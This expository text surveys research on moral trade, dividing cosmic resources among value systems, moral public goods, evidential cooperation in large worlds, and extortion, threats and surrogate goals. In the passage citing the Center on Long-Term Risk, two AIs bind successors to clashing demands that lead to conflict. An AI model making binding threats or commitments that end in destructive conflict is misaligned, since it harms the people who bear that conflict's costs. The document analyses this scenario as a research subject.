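On a graph with one side's score on each axis, the best available compromises form a curve from total victory for one side to total victory for the other. A contest that the first side wins with probability p has an expected score of 100p for the first side and 100(1 − p) for the second. These scores always add up to 100, so every contest lies on the straight line between the two victories. A compromise can be better than a contest for both sides only if it lies above that line, with scores that add up to more than 100.

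The welfarists' proposal totals 120. Both sides prefer it to a contest as long as each has a 40% to 60% chance of winning. If the welfarists had a 70% chance, they would reject it and hold out for a point on the curve closer to their own victory. The stronger side therefore gets more of what it wants, whether or not it deserves to. Tomasik finds this regrettable but sees no way to avoid it.

The Earth party and the happiness party can both score nearly 100 at once, so their curve is almost ideal. Exact opposites have only the straight line, because whatever one side gains the other loses. The same is true of two linear parties that want every star for different purposes, if all stars are alike and no use of a star serves both. They gain nothing from a compromise except what they save by not fighting.

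The value an agent places on resources can even grow faster than the resources themselves. Tomasik imagines an agent that wants to build one enormous happy brain and thinks the brain's value grows with the square of its size. To this agent, half of all matter is worth a quarter as much as all of it, but an even chance of getting all of it is worth half as much. Two such agents would rather toss a coin for the universe than divide it. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

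According to Pelc, political polarisation flattens the curve. If people's opinions on every issue line up with their party, opponents struggle to find issues that one side cares about a lot and the other hardly at all. At the other extreme, if everyone cared about a different issue and was indifferent to the rest, perfect trade could give them all as much as if they had agreed from the start.

Parties may also fail to reach an agreement that would help both. Tomasik suggests that one reason is that they disagree about who would win. If the ecologists and the welfarists each think they have a 70% chance of winning, both will turn down a compromise worth 60. Some people also hold certain values sacred, and offering them money can make them less willing to compromise. They may be more willing to give up one sacred thing in return for another.

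### What a very advanced society could still trade

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought expects one common reason for trade to weaken as technology improves. Investors often trade because they make different predictions, and with advice from superintelligent AI they might disagree less. Other differences would remain:

| Difference | One group | Another group |
|---|---|---|
| Type of resource | Wants rocky planets warm enough to live on | Wants to preserve the most beautiful regions of space |
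| Location | Cares most about our own solar system | Values distant galaxies just as much |
| Time | Wants resources soon, to help people alive now | Does not mind waiting |
| Risk | Wants to be sure of what it gets | Will accept a galaxy that aliens may already have settled |

These differences help even parties with linear values. In one of Tomasik's examples, an AI that maximises paperclips competes with a group that wants as many flourishing minds as possible. The AI needs planets for their iron and carbon, and the group needs stars for their energy. Suppose each side cares about only one of these resources and has an even chance of winning them all. Without a deal, each side gets half of what it needs on average. If they agree that the AI will take the planets and the group will take the stars, both get everything they need.

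Forethought's division of the galaxies gives the Milky Way to a common-sense utopia and everything else to total utilitarians. This deal relies on the groups differing in which locations they value. The next table compares it with a contest for everything. The common-sense group's score is the share of the Milky Way it controls, and the utilitarians' score is their share of all 10^20 stars.

| Common-sense group's chance of winning | Contest: common-sense group | Contest: total utilitarians | Deal: common-sense group | Deal: total utilitarians |
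|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 1% | 100% | 99.9999998% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 99.9999998% |
| 1% | 1% | 99% | 100% | 99.9999998% |

The deal is better for both groups unless the common-sense group's chance of winning is below two in a billion. If everyone alive had an equal chance of winning, a common-sense group of about 16 people would be large enough for the deal to be better for both. A small group of utilitarians would gain just as much from a deal with a large common-sense majority.

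The result is less certain if the groups already own their shares. Utilitarians who own 1% of every galaxy can offer their part of the Milky Way in exchange for the other galaxies, which is a good deal for people who want their whole home galaxy. But people who would be equally happy with any few hundred billion stars have no reason to trade, just as there was no reason to trade under the satiable theory with 30% of the universe.

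### Everyday values near Earth

In *Stratified Utopia*, Cleo Nardo extends this kind of division to the whole future. Resources near Earth go to everyday values, and distant galaxies go to more "exotic" values, such as maximising total wellbeing. The future is divided into layers that become stranger with distance. The innermost layer resembles today's world without factory farming or extreme poverty. Further out, people live for centuries, have mechanical bodies or inhabit simulations. The outermost layer might contain nobody, only matter arranged according to some ideal theory of value.

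Nardo illustrates the bargain with a simple model. The everyday side values all the nearby resources at 100 and all the distant ones at 1, while the exotic side values the nearby ones at 1 and the distant ones at 100. If they split both kinds equally, each side scores 50.5. If the everyday side takes everything nearby and the exotic side takes everything distant, each scores 100. This second division is the Nash solution when bargaining starts from the equal split. Neither side has diminishing returns in this model, so the whole gain comes from their different preferences about location.

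Nardo estimates that a future like this has about a 5% chance of coming about. The estimate is the product of the probabilities of four premises:

1. Resources go to the values that care about them most (75%).
2. Everyday and exotic values have comparable influence when the division happens (50%).
3. They still want different resources at that time (45%).
4. The division lasts (30%).

Nardo calls the multiplication naive and gives a range of 5–10% in a reply to a reader. Multiplying is correct only if each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true. The second premise may also be stronger than necessary, since groups with very unequal chances of winning could both gain from the Milky Way deal.

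Nardo supports the first premise by arguing that markets, bargaining and even war could all lead to a similar division, because each side would fight hardest for the resources it valued most. One reader replied that a war would more likely end with the winner taking everything. The reader also thought Nardo had started from an attractive future and then looked for reasons to expect it, and Nardo agreed that this was a fair criticism.

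Nardo also worries that aliens could leave humanity with too little to satisfy everyday values, perhaps as few as 100,000 galaxies. But the Milky Way would be only 0.001% of that, so the exotic side would lose very little by giving it up.

In Nardo's version, the exotic side might take 99% of the stars, which Nardo concedes "isn't nice". Nardo defends the fairness of this division on the grounds that each side gets about 99% of what it wants. Judging fairness by counting stars would be like measuring the value of goods by the gold, land or labour that went into them, an approach with a poor record in economics.

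This defence depends on the everyday side having little use for more stars. If people would want many more after careful reflection, the division satisfies only the values they hold now. Nardo also considers the opposite complaint, that exotic values deserve an even larger share because they can achieve more with it.

People in the inner layers might also have reason to complain, because by most measures of wellbeing their lives would be worse than lives in the outer layers. Nardo would keep them from learning about the outer layers so that ordinary life does not seem trivial to them. To address the complaint, Nardo suggests moving people outwards when they die, if they would endorse this on reflection.

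Some disagreements don't fit the scheme. A reader described one person who sees nature as a place of terrible suffering and another who would find life in an environment managed entirely by AI a kind of torture. Nardo replied that people who worry about suffering in nature usually care about scale, so they would care far more about the distant galaxies. That might make it easier to agree about the Earth, but not if others wanted to fill those galaxies with wildlife.

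### Hybrid goods

The trades over stars and planets give different resources to different parties, whereas a hybrid good uses the same resources to satisfy two value systems. For example, Forethought suggests that people who value only bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could create a society whose members are very blissful and very wise.

Another Forethought essay, on moral public goods, gives a numerical example. One party wants as much pleasure as possible, the other wants as much freedom as possible, and each controls one galaxy. If they act separately, each achieves half of what it could with both galaxies. If they instead fill both galaxies with a society that scores h on each party's scale, where 1 is the best possible use, each party's result rises from 0.5 to h, a factor of 2h. Even if the society were 99.999% as good as possible by both standards, neither party would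 quite double its result. Forethought therefore considers the gains from trade between two linear parties fairly limited.

The same limit applies to any trade between two equally powerful linear parties, including trades over planets and location. A weaker party can gain by a larger factor. Suppose one party controls 90% of the stars and the other 10%, and a hybrid good scores 0.8 by both standards. The stronger party would refuse to use every star for the hybrid, because its score would fall from 0.9 to 0.8. But if they use 40% of the stars for the hybrid and the rest for the stronger party's favourite purpose, the stronger party scores 0.92 and the weaker party 0.32. Such a mixture can help both parties whenever the hybrid's two scores add up to more than 1, which is Tomasik's condition on a different scale.

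The possible gain grows with the number of parties, but a good hybrid becomes harder to find. If 100 linear parties each control 1% of the stars, all of them could gain almost a hundredfold, but only if a single use of resources were nearly ideal for all 100. Forethought doubts that such a use would usually exist. It sees more promise in goods that everybody values at least a little and that large groups could pool resources to produce.

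Satiable values don't need a hybrid, because each can be nearly satisfied with a few stars of its own. Tomasik gives the example of egoists who each want one immortal copy of themselves. If everyone kept to a compromise, an egoist with a one-in-eight-billion chance of winning the whole universe would be almost certain to get the copy, and so would all the others.

Even two parties with linear values may rarely find a good hybrid. Forethought expects that the best use of a star under such values will often be very specific. For example, a mind designed for the greatest possible pleasure might have little use for freedom, and small changes to its design could lose most of its value.

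Having similar values does not necessarily help groups trade. Forethought imagines Annie and Bob, who both think worship is extremely important but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. No act of worship can honour both gods, so Annie and Bob have little to offer each other, even though they seem to have more in common with each other than with Claudia. Either could make a better deal with Claudia, for instance by worshipping in a forest she wants to protect.

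## Paying together for goods that everyone values a little

Annie and Bob, who worship different gods, could find little to offer each other. But both might also care slightly about whether people in distant galaxies live happily. If enough people care a little about the same thing, they can all gain by paying for it together, even if their values are linear, so that no small share of resources would satisfy any of them. Forethought calls something a "moral public good" if many people want it to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. Examples include poverty relief in distant countries and an end to factory farming.

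Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with "consensium", Forethought's name for whatever best satisfies the values they all share. Everyone values both uses linearly, but values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of consensium.

If they act separately, each person chooses simulations and gets a value of 1. If they all switch to consensium, each person gives up a galaxy worth 1 and gets a million galaxies worth 0.001 each, for a total of 1,000. This makes everyone a thousand times better off by their own standards without anyone becoming more generous.

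Two equally powerful linear parties who share a hybrid good can at most double their results. Here the gain grows with the number of people who join. A group of 2,000 would double its members' results, but a group of fewer than 1,000 would leave its members worse off.

### From poor relief to galaxies

Forethought traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman's *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). Friedman wrote that the sight of poverty distressed him, and that he benefited equally from its relief whether he or someone else paid. People might therefore be willing to contribute only if everybody else did. He thought public pressure could get everyone to contribute in small communities, but much less easily in large, impersonal ones.

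Hochman and Rodgers (1969), in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution*, turned this into an economic theory. They objected to the standard view that redistribution brings no benefit to the people who pay for it. In their example, Mutt earns $10,000, Jeff earns $3,000, and Mutt is happier when Jeff's income rises. Each dollar Mutt transfers benefits them both, until the next dollar would be worth as much to Mutt in his own pocket as in Jeff's. If Mutt cares too little, even the first dollar is a loss to him. With only two people, Mutt would probably give Jeff the money directly. With many potential donors, each may leave it to the others, and Hochman and Rodgers suggested that this problem could be the reason for having a government.

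In *Moral public goods*, Christiano (2020) imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns 10,000 times as much as a peasant. Welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so a dollar is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble. Each noble cares as much about themselves as about all the peasants combined, so they care a million times as much about themselves as about any one peasant. To a noble, a dollar given to a peasant is therefore worth only 1% as much as a dollar kept. But a tax of one dollar on every noble sends $1,000 to the peasants, which each noble values ten times as much as the dollar they pay.

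Christiano's nobles barely prefer a 90% income tax, with the proceeds shared equally, to no tax, because it divides a noble's income by 9.90 and multiplies a peasant's by 9.99. Their favourite rate would be about 45%, which makes the two classes' total incomes equal.

Christiano was replying to David Friedman's claim that if almost everyone wants to feed the hungry, someone charitable will do it without the state. Christiano's example works across a wide range of how much the nobles care, though one reader objected that it requires them to care just enough to support the tax but not enough to give. They could care almost ten times less and still want some tax, or almost a hundred times more and still give nothing on their own. This thousandfold range equals the number of nobles, so it would be far wider in a country with millions of taxpayers.

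### Three ways to spend $100 trillion

Forethought's other example adds ordinary needs. Ten billion people have $100 trillion between them, and each person's utility is

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10^-12)g,

where x is the person's spending on basic goods, y is their spending on simulations of themselves, and g is everybody's total spending on consensium. The first two terms describe the buyer of basics and simulations from earlier.

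As before, a person acting alone spends $400 on basics and the rest on simulations, because the value of an extra dollar spent on basics, 1/(2√x), falls to 0.025 at $400. A dollar spent on consensium adds only 5 × 10^-12, so nobody buys any.

If all ten billion people agree to match one another's spending, each dollar that a person spends on consensium brings it ten billion dollars in total. To that person, the dollar is worth 10^10 × 5 × 10^-12 = 0.05, twice as much as a dollar spent on simulations. An extra dollar spent on basics is worth 1/(2√x), which falls below 0.05 once x exceeds $100, so each person spends $100 on basics and the rest on consensium.

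| Who controls the money | Basics | Simulations | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictator | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people, coordinated | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Coordination raises each person's utility from 260 to 505. The gain is much smaller than in the first example because each person values simulations five billion times as much as consensium, and there are only ten billion people. If only four billion people took part, a dollar of consensium would be worth 0.02 to each, and they would go back to buying simulations.

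How many people need to share power for this to work depends on how strongly they prefer their private goods to the shared ones. Forethought considers ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible.

How strongly people care about shared goods may matter little, as long as it passes the threshold. In the first example, someone who valued simulations 100,000 times as much as consensium would still prefer that everyone switch. Which good people share matters more, because if they agreed on something worthless or cruel, coordination would direct the galaxies to that.

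### Free riding

Everybody in the first example wants the switch to happen, but each person would rather not take part. Someone who keeps their own galaxy for simulations while the other 999,999 people switch gets 1 + 999.999, or 1,000.999, instead of 1,000. Everyone has the same incentive, and if they all act on it, each gets 1. Economists call this free riding. It is hard to prevent because consensium benefits everyone who values it, including those who contributed nothing.

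Governments solve the free-rider problem by forcing people to pay. Forethought thinks this is the best available method, although it also makes people pay for goods they don't value and can leave a minority's favourite goods unfunded. Forethought therefore favours widely shared power under one government, or a few, that can tax people for goods they vote for, because millions of independent states would face the free-rider problem again. Christiano gives a present-day example in which everyone in rich countries cares equally about themselves, their country and the world. Each country acting alone might send 10% of its redistribution abroad, but its citizens would prefer a treaty under which every country sent 50%.

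Social norms can also make people contribute, because they want praise and fear disapproval. Like Milton Friedman, Forethought doubts that this works in large groups, and suggests a limit of hundreds or thousands of people. Norms are also hard to renegotiate if they require the wrong contribution or if the penalties for breaking them are too harsh.

Voluntary contracts would avoid coercion. Under an assurance contract, signers pay only if enough other people sign. If the contract requires everyone's signature, nobody can free-ride, but one refusal stops it from taking effect. If each of a million people signed with a probability of 99.9999%, the contract would take effect only 37% of the time.

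A contract that needs 90% of people to sign can still take effect if some refuse. But each person has a reason to sign only if their signature might decide the outcome. In Forethought's model, N people can each pledge $1, and each values a dollar of shared spending as much as m dollars of private spending. Success is worth 0.9mN dollars to each person, including those who didn't sign. Forethought looks for an equilibrium in which everyone signs with the same probability and is indifferent between signing and not signing. The table gives the solutions for four cases.

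| People | Value of m | Worth of success to each person | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | $9 | 33% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | $900 | 81% |
| 100 million | 0.001% | $900 | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 0.1% | $90,000 | 99% |

(For the third case, Forethought gives a chance of 0.001%, which does not follow from its equation.) In the second and third cases, everyone would get $900 of value for $1, but one signature among 100 million is much less likely to be decisive than one among a million. The million galaxy owners match the second case, so their contract would have a good chance of succeeding. The model may underestimate the chance of success because it assumes that everyone behaves alike. If people knew which 90% the contract depended on, each of them would have a reason to sign, though everyone would want to be in the other 10%.

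Other designs don't remove the temptation to free-ride. A "dominant" assurance contract pays signers a little if it fails, but people still decline to sign, hoping it will succeed without them. Forethought cites a proof by Saijo and Yamato (2010) that, within certain classes of one-round mechanisms, no voluntary design can guarantee that everyone will contribute to a good that is open to all. Designs with several rounds, in which people can see who has already paid, might do better, but Forethought has looked at them less closely.

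Advanced technology could make commitments more reliable, but it could also create a new way to cheat. Suppose an organiser can tell exactly what each person values and offers the contract only to people who would benefit. Someone who expects this could alter their own mind to stop caring about consensium. The organiser would then leave them out, and the others would pay for what they originally wanted. If everyone did this, nobody would be left to pay. The organiser could respond by promising to include everyone who had ever cared about consensium, but people might hurry to change their values before the promise was made.

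### When coordination or equality does not help

Forethought does not know whether people will have linear preferences, so it also considers other kinds. In the model of a person as two bargaining halves, the Nash solution maximises x^a × g^b, where x is private spending and g is the person's own spending on consensium. If coordination makes each dollar spent on consensium N times as effective, the product becomes x^a × (Ng)^b, or N^b × x^a × g^b. The factor N^b is the same for every division of the budget, so it doesn't change which division is best. People with these preferences would therefore spend the same fraction on consensium whether or not they coordinated, and however widely they shared power.

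This result holds only if value rises with spending in a similar way in both halves. If the private half has logarithmic value, ln(1 + x), and the shared half has linear value, g, the person maximises ln(1 + x) × g. Someone with 100 units of wealth then spends about 23% privately, and someone with a million spends about 8%. Forethought notes that the value of the shared half in this model depends on what this person spends, not on the total. Strictly speaking, this good is therefore private, which is why other people's contributions have no effect.

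With diminishing returns, distributing power can backfire if people don't coordinate. Suppose 100 people share 100 units of resources, and each person's utility is √x + √g, where g is now everyone's total spending on the shared good. The same formula applies to a dictator who owns all 100 units.

| Who controls the resources | Share spent on the shared good |
|---|---|
| 100 people, no coordination | 1% |
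| One dictator | 50% |
| 100 people, coordinated | 99% |

The dictator's private wants eventually level off, which leaves more for the shared good. A hundred separate owners each satisfy their own private wants first, and each would rather let the others contribute. Coordination multiplies the effect of every contribution, which more than makes up for both problems.

Under other preferences, a dictator funds more of the shared good than even a coordinated group does. Suppose each person values one unit of private goods but nothing beyond that, and cares too little about the shared good to give up any of that unit, even if everyone else would do the same. A dictator with 200 units then keeps one and spends 199 on the shared good, while a group of 100 people with the same 200 units keeps 100 and spends 100. When resources are vast, this difference becomes tiny as a share of the total. If each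 of ten billion people wanted one star out of 10^20, the group would keep only one part in 10^10 of the stars.

A larger problem is that people may prefer to coordinate around something narrower. Forethought imagines a world of ten billion people, one billion of whom belong to the same nation and care about its interests. Each of these nationalists values a unit of spending on simulations at 1, on the nation at 0.01 and on consensium at 0.0001. If all one billion contribute a unit to the nation, the total is worth 10^9 × 0.01, or ten million, to each of them. If everyone in the world contributes a unit to consensium instead, the total is worth only 10^10 × 0.0001, or one million, to each nationalist. The nationalists therefore prefer their own coalition. They would join the wider one only if they valued the nation less than ten times as much as consensium.

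If the world consisted of ten such nations, consensium would get nothing even though everybody valued it. Smaller coalitions may also pay for things that outsiders dislike, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers. And these deals are useful only when people's values partly overlap, because people with no values in common have no shared good to pay for, and people who agree on everything don't need a deal.

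### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

Forethought suggests another route, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which needs neither taxes nor contracts. The idea is that people can gain by cooperating with distant agents they can never contact, because similar agents tend to make similar decisions. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) introduced ECL with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter.

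Twenty players each choose, without communicating, whether to give every other player $2 or take $5 for themselves. Whatever the others do, each player gets more by taking the $5. But if everyone takes, each player gets $5, while if everyone gives, each gets $38. If the players are exact copies of one another, they will all make the same choice, so each can expect $38 from giving and $5 from taking.

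The players needn't be copies. If a player's decision to give raises the probability that each of the other 19 gives by c, the player can expect 19 × $2 × c more from them. This exceeds the $5 cost if c is above about 13%. With more players, a much weaker correlation is enough. Oesterheld points out that if one agent's cooperation makes each of a billion others 1% more likely to cooperate, that agent can expect ten million more to do so.

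The universe may contain vast numbers of civilisations too far away ever to affect one another. An agent who spends a dollar on self-simulations gets evidence that similar agents are doing the same, but values only the simulations made by its exact copies. An agent who spends the dollar on consensium gets evidence that all the similar agents who share that value are buying it too, and cares about everything they buy. Forethought expresses the advantage as a multiplier:

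number of correlated agents who share the agent's consensus values ÷ number who share its private values.

For example, if 10^12 correlated agents valued consensium and 100 of them were exact copies, the multiplier would be 10^10. The dictator with $100 trillion valued simulations five billion times as much as consensium, so this multiplier would lead even the dictator to spend almost everything on consensium. Agents would not be tempted to free ride, because an agent who kept its money would have to expect the others to keep theirs.

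### A contested decision theory

The argument depends on treating one's own choice as evidence about what others will choose. Evidential decision theory recommends the act with the best expected outcome, given everything the act indicates about the world. Causal decision theory considers only what the act causes. Our choices can't affect a civilisation beyond our reach, so a causal decision theorist has no reason to fund consensium because of that civilisation.

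Philosophers disagree about which decision theory is right. In Newcomb's problem, an accurate predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it predicted that the player would leave a smaller, visible sum behind. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because people who do so usually find it full. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is already inside. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% of professional philosophers favoured taking both and 20% taking only the closed box, and specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both. Oesterheld finds the arguments against causal decision theory more convincing, and notes that several newer theories also support cooperation between similar agents.

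The philosopher David Lewis accused evidential decision theory of "managing the news", like an ostrich that hides from a danger instead of avoiding it. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, question this charge. To know how well an act would turn out, a person needs to consider only the worlds in which they perform it, so it seems natural to ask what else is likely to be true in those worlds.

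Even if evidential decision theory is correct, the multiplier may be small. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023) shows that trade depends on how many of the other agents an agent expects to have different values. If it expects 90% to share its values and 10% to hold another set, those who receive a concession must gain more than nine times as much as those who make it lose. If everyone expects all the others to share their values, no trade is possible.

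In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that people's decisions may well be much more correlated with those of agents who share their values. If 99% of the correlated agents who value consensium also share a person's private values, such as a wish to spread a particular culture, the multiplier is only about 1.01. The objection is weaker if the private value is something like the person's own comfort, since no distant agent cares about that particular person. Forethought's authors disagree about how strongly agents' values correlate with their ways of deciding.

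Correlation may also be fragile. Buhler argues in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023) that two versions of the same person on different days might reach unrelated decisions because of their mood or how they heard about the idea. An agent correlated with someone very different would be hard to identify, and its values would be hard to predict. People who tried to help such agents would probably make concessions and get nothing in return. Oesterheld thinks that biological and cultural evolution offer at least weak clues about what distant agents want. Consensium makes the guess easier in one respect, since an agent needs to know only which values the others share. But Forethought acknowledges that these might be little more than survival, growth and knowledge, which are useful for almost any purpose but not necessarily valuable in themselves.

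## Opposed values and threats

People can pool resources to create consensium only if their values overlap. The argument for small shares requires less agreement. It assumes only that nobody minds how others use their shares, apart from not having those resources for themselves, which is why Bostrom and colleagues require that a value face "no direct opposition".

The happiness party and an AI that maximises paperclips only compete for stars. If the AI receives a billionth of them, the happiness party loses a billionth of what it wanted. But people who condemn fights to the death object to them even in a distant galaxy. Some may think nobody should hold such fights, whatever the benefits. Others may weigh the fights against good things elsewhere, but think one region of suffering outweighs many regions of happiness.

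### What a billionth of the stars can cost

Suppose that a party devoted to fights to the death receives a billionth of the 10^20 stars, or 10^11 stars, and fills them with arenas. Everyone else uses the remaining stars for flourishing lives. How much the arenas reduce the outcome's value for the others depends on how their views add up goods and bads.

A view that counts goods and bads jointly subtracts the bads from the goods and then applies its value function to the difference. A view that counts them separately applies a function to each total and then subtracts. The order makes no difference for a linear view, but it can reverse a ranking for a view with a ceiling. Forethought compares a mixed world, with ten units of good and one of bad, to a pure world with five units of good and no bad. If the function is x/(x + 1), joint counting gives the mixed world 0.90 and the pure world 0.83.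 Separate counting gives the mixed world only 10/11 − 1/2, or 0.41, while the pure world stays at 0.83 and ranks higher.

The table applies both methods to the arenas. The saturating views use the earlier function, 1 − e^(−x/s), with a saturation scale of ten billion stars. An outcome as good as an empty universe scores 0, and the best possible future scores 1. Except in the third row, a star's worth of fighting is as bad as a star's worth of flourishing is good, before saturation.

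| View | Score with the arenas | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, indifferent to the fights | 1 − 10^-9 | a billionth |
| Linear, bads weigh the same as goods | 1 − 2 × 10^-9 | two billionths |
| Linear, bads weigh a billion times as much | just below 0 | everything |
| Saturating, counted jointly | almost 1 | almost nothing |
| Saturating, counted separately, bads level off too | 0.00005 | 99.995% |
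| Saturating, counted separately, no limit on bads | −9 | ten times the value of the best future |

In the last two rows, the arenas occupy ten times the saturation scale. At that size, they do nearly all the harm possible if the harm from bads levels off, and far more harm than the goods can make up for if it doesn't.

Forethought's own example is more extreme. It uses 10^22 stars and a view on which a good society around a single star already achieves half of all possible value. If the view treats bads in the same way, one bad star system does at least half of all possible harm. The future then can't score above 0.5, however well people use the other stars. In the same proportion, a world with today's wealth of about $400 trillion could not afford to spend even four millionths of a cent on bad things. (Forethought gives a smaller sum, which does not follow from its figures.)

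On views like this, the amount of good that nearly satisfies the view is also the amount of bad that nearly ruins it, so views that are easier to satisfy are also easier to ruin. This is a problem for the argument for small shares, which relies on values that are easy to satisfy. The problem doesn't arise for values with a limited object, such as those of the Earth party, which cares only about what happens on Earth.

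Joint counting avoids it too, but has its own strange result. Suppose N galaxies of good exactly balance one galaxy of bad. A future with a million bad galaxies and N million good ones is then no better than extinction. If one more star supports a good society, that future becomes mostly great. Forethought finds it hard to believe that so small a change could matter so much.

It also matters whether there is a limit to how bad a world can be. Forethought thinks any meaningful limit is implausible. On a joint view with such a limit, people in a terrible world should accept a gamble with even odds of adding vastly more suffering or adding just enough good to cancel the existing suffering. Without a limit, the risk of a very bad future can outweigh everything else. In one of Forethought's illustrations, the best future scores 1 and the worst scores −10,000. A one-in-10,000 chance of the worst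 future then makes extinction preferable, even if the best future is otherwise certain.

### Extortion and trade

The arenas' owners want the fights for their own sake, but someone who doesn't care about fights could also threaten to hold them in order to be paid not to. Forethought imagines that Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not. Alice can commit to mistreating a great many animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. Whether or not he pays, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. In a moral trade, by contrast, both sides think the deal makes the world better.

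The blog post *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* summarises extortion as "Give me something I want or I'll hurt you", even if doing so also harms the person making the threat. Ordinary bargainers also threaten to walk away, so extortion differs in how the threatened outcome compares with what would have happened without the demand. A useful test is whether the target would benefit from being known to refuse. If Alice knows that Bob never gives in to extortion, she has no reason to threaten him, so he is better off. A shopkeeper known never to sell anything would be worse off.

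The test is hard to apply when nobody knows what the default is, as with the neighbour who might have wanted the extra storey or only the money. Some groups might even remove that distinction by modifying themselves so that they really would produce things others consider bad unless paid, as Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* points out.

A threat can change a bargain without anyone carrying it out. Suppose that Alice and Bob have equal weight and linear values, and want the stars for different purposes. If they fail to agree, the stars stay empty and both score 0, so the Nash solution gives each of them half. Now suppose that Alice can commit herself to mistreating animals if the talks fail. This would cost her 0.01 and lower Bob's score to −1. If Alice receives a share a, the Nash solution maximises

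(a + 0.01) × (1 − a + 1),

which is greatest at a = 0.995. Bob's share falls from 50% to 0.5%, although nobody has hurt an animal.

If Bob could make an equally damaging threat against Alice, the threats would cancel out and each of them would again get half. But Bob may think it wrong to threaten people, or may not want to produce anything terrible. Forethought worries that people with the correct moral view will be less willing than others to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources through extortion even if no threat is carried out.

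*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, an essay on bargaining theory, objects to disagreement points like Alice's. She plans to hurt Bob only because she knows that he will give in and divide the gains from agreement. If Bob treated 0 as his disagreement point whatever she threatened, he would keep his half and she would have no reason to threaten him. But Alice might not believe him, or might already have committed herself to the threat.

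### When threats are carried out

If both sides understood the situation perfectly, neither would need to carry out a threat, because both would prefer a deal. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes how two AIs could fail to reach one. Each AI binds a successor to demand 60% of some resource before it can check what the other has done. The demands add up to 120%, so conflict follows. Either AI could have promised to back down if the demands clashed, but it might fear that the other would exploit the promise by asking for more.

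Forethought considers what would happen if executed threats took up 1% of all resources. If bads weigh the same as goods, even the worst possible use of that 1% lowers the value of the future only from 1 to 0.98. If bads weigh a hundred times as much, its value is 0.99 − 1, or −0.01, which is worse than an empty universe. Bads could weigh this much because a moral view gives priority to suffering, or because terrible things take far fewer resources to produce than good ones.

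The next table gives Forethought's conclusions about whether trade and compromise would lead to a mostly-great future, one that scores above 0.5. The middle column assumes that executed threats take up a small but meaningful fraction of resources.

| Type of view | With executed threats | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on value, joint counting, bads not much heavier than goods | Mostly great: likely | Mostly great |
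| Ceiling on value, joint counting, bads much heavier | Mostly great: unlikely | Mostly great |
| Ceiling on value, separate counting, bads limited to a similar or somewhat larger size | No better than an empty universe | Mostly great |
| Ceiling on value, separate counting, bads unlimited or with a far lower limit | Probably worse than an empty universe | Mostly great |
| No ceiling, bads not much heavier | Uncertain, and unlikely unless the view is unusually compatible with others | Not mostly great |
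| No ceiling, bads much heavier | Mostly great: unlikely | Not mostly great |

The right-hand column is less well supported than the middle one. Forethought bases it on a general remark that, without threats, only linear views would miss a mostly-great future. But the arenas' owners threaten nobody, and their billionth of the stars is still disastrous if goods and bads are counted separately. By Forethought's figures, a single bad star system is enough to spoil the future on some of these views. On those views, preventing threats would therefore help only if people also produced almost nothing bad for other reasons, such as profit, entertainment or indifference.

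The middle column also has little research behind it. Forethought has not studied threats in depth, and notes that researchers publish little about them because discussing threats can make them more likely. It still concludes that preventing threats from being carried out is worth considerable sacrifice, since most of the views it considers are sensitive to whether they are.

### Bans and surrogate goals

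One remedy is to make threats illegal. Most legal systems already punish blackmail and threats of violence, and many let people escape contracts they signed under duress. But the law must also allow ordinary pressure. Bob may lawfully ask Alice for money and tell her he will be sad if she refuses, even if that distresses her. Forethought observes that no legal system yet prohibits every threat that destroys value, which suggests that it is hard to separate such threats from ordinary pressure.

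A ban on threats also needs support from people who could gain by making them. In the example, Alice would lose 49.5% of the stars by agreeing to a ban. She might accept if she feared that others would threaten her, but not if others could damage little that she cared about. Forethought is therefore unsure whether everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or whether it would stay in force.

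Surrogate goals are meant to make executed threats harmless. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's research guide *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann gives the example of someone who fears death threats and decides to care just as much about preventing the creation of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere instead. If the target refuses to pay and the extortionist carries out the threat, the sphere is made and nobody dies.

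Bob could likewise come to care about platinum spheres as much as about animals. If Alice then carried out a threat with 1% of the stars, the future would score 0.99 by Bob's original values instead of −0.01. But he would be just as anxious to satisfy her, so the bargain would still leave him with 0.5% of the stars. Baumann acknowledges that surrogate goals don't prevent the loss of resources, and suggests combining them with other defences.

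For the method to work, Alice must believe that Bob really cares about the spheres, and threatening to make them must suit her at least as well as threatening animals. Otherwise she will threaten the animals, but if the spheres suit her much better, Bob invites more extortion. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that Bob may not know enough about Alice's costs to get this balance right. Bob would also be more convincing if he spent resources on preventing spheres, since people judge what others value partly by what they do, but he wants to avoid that waste.

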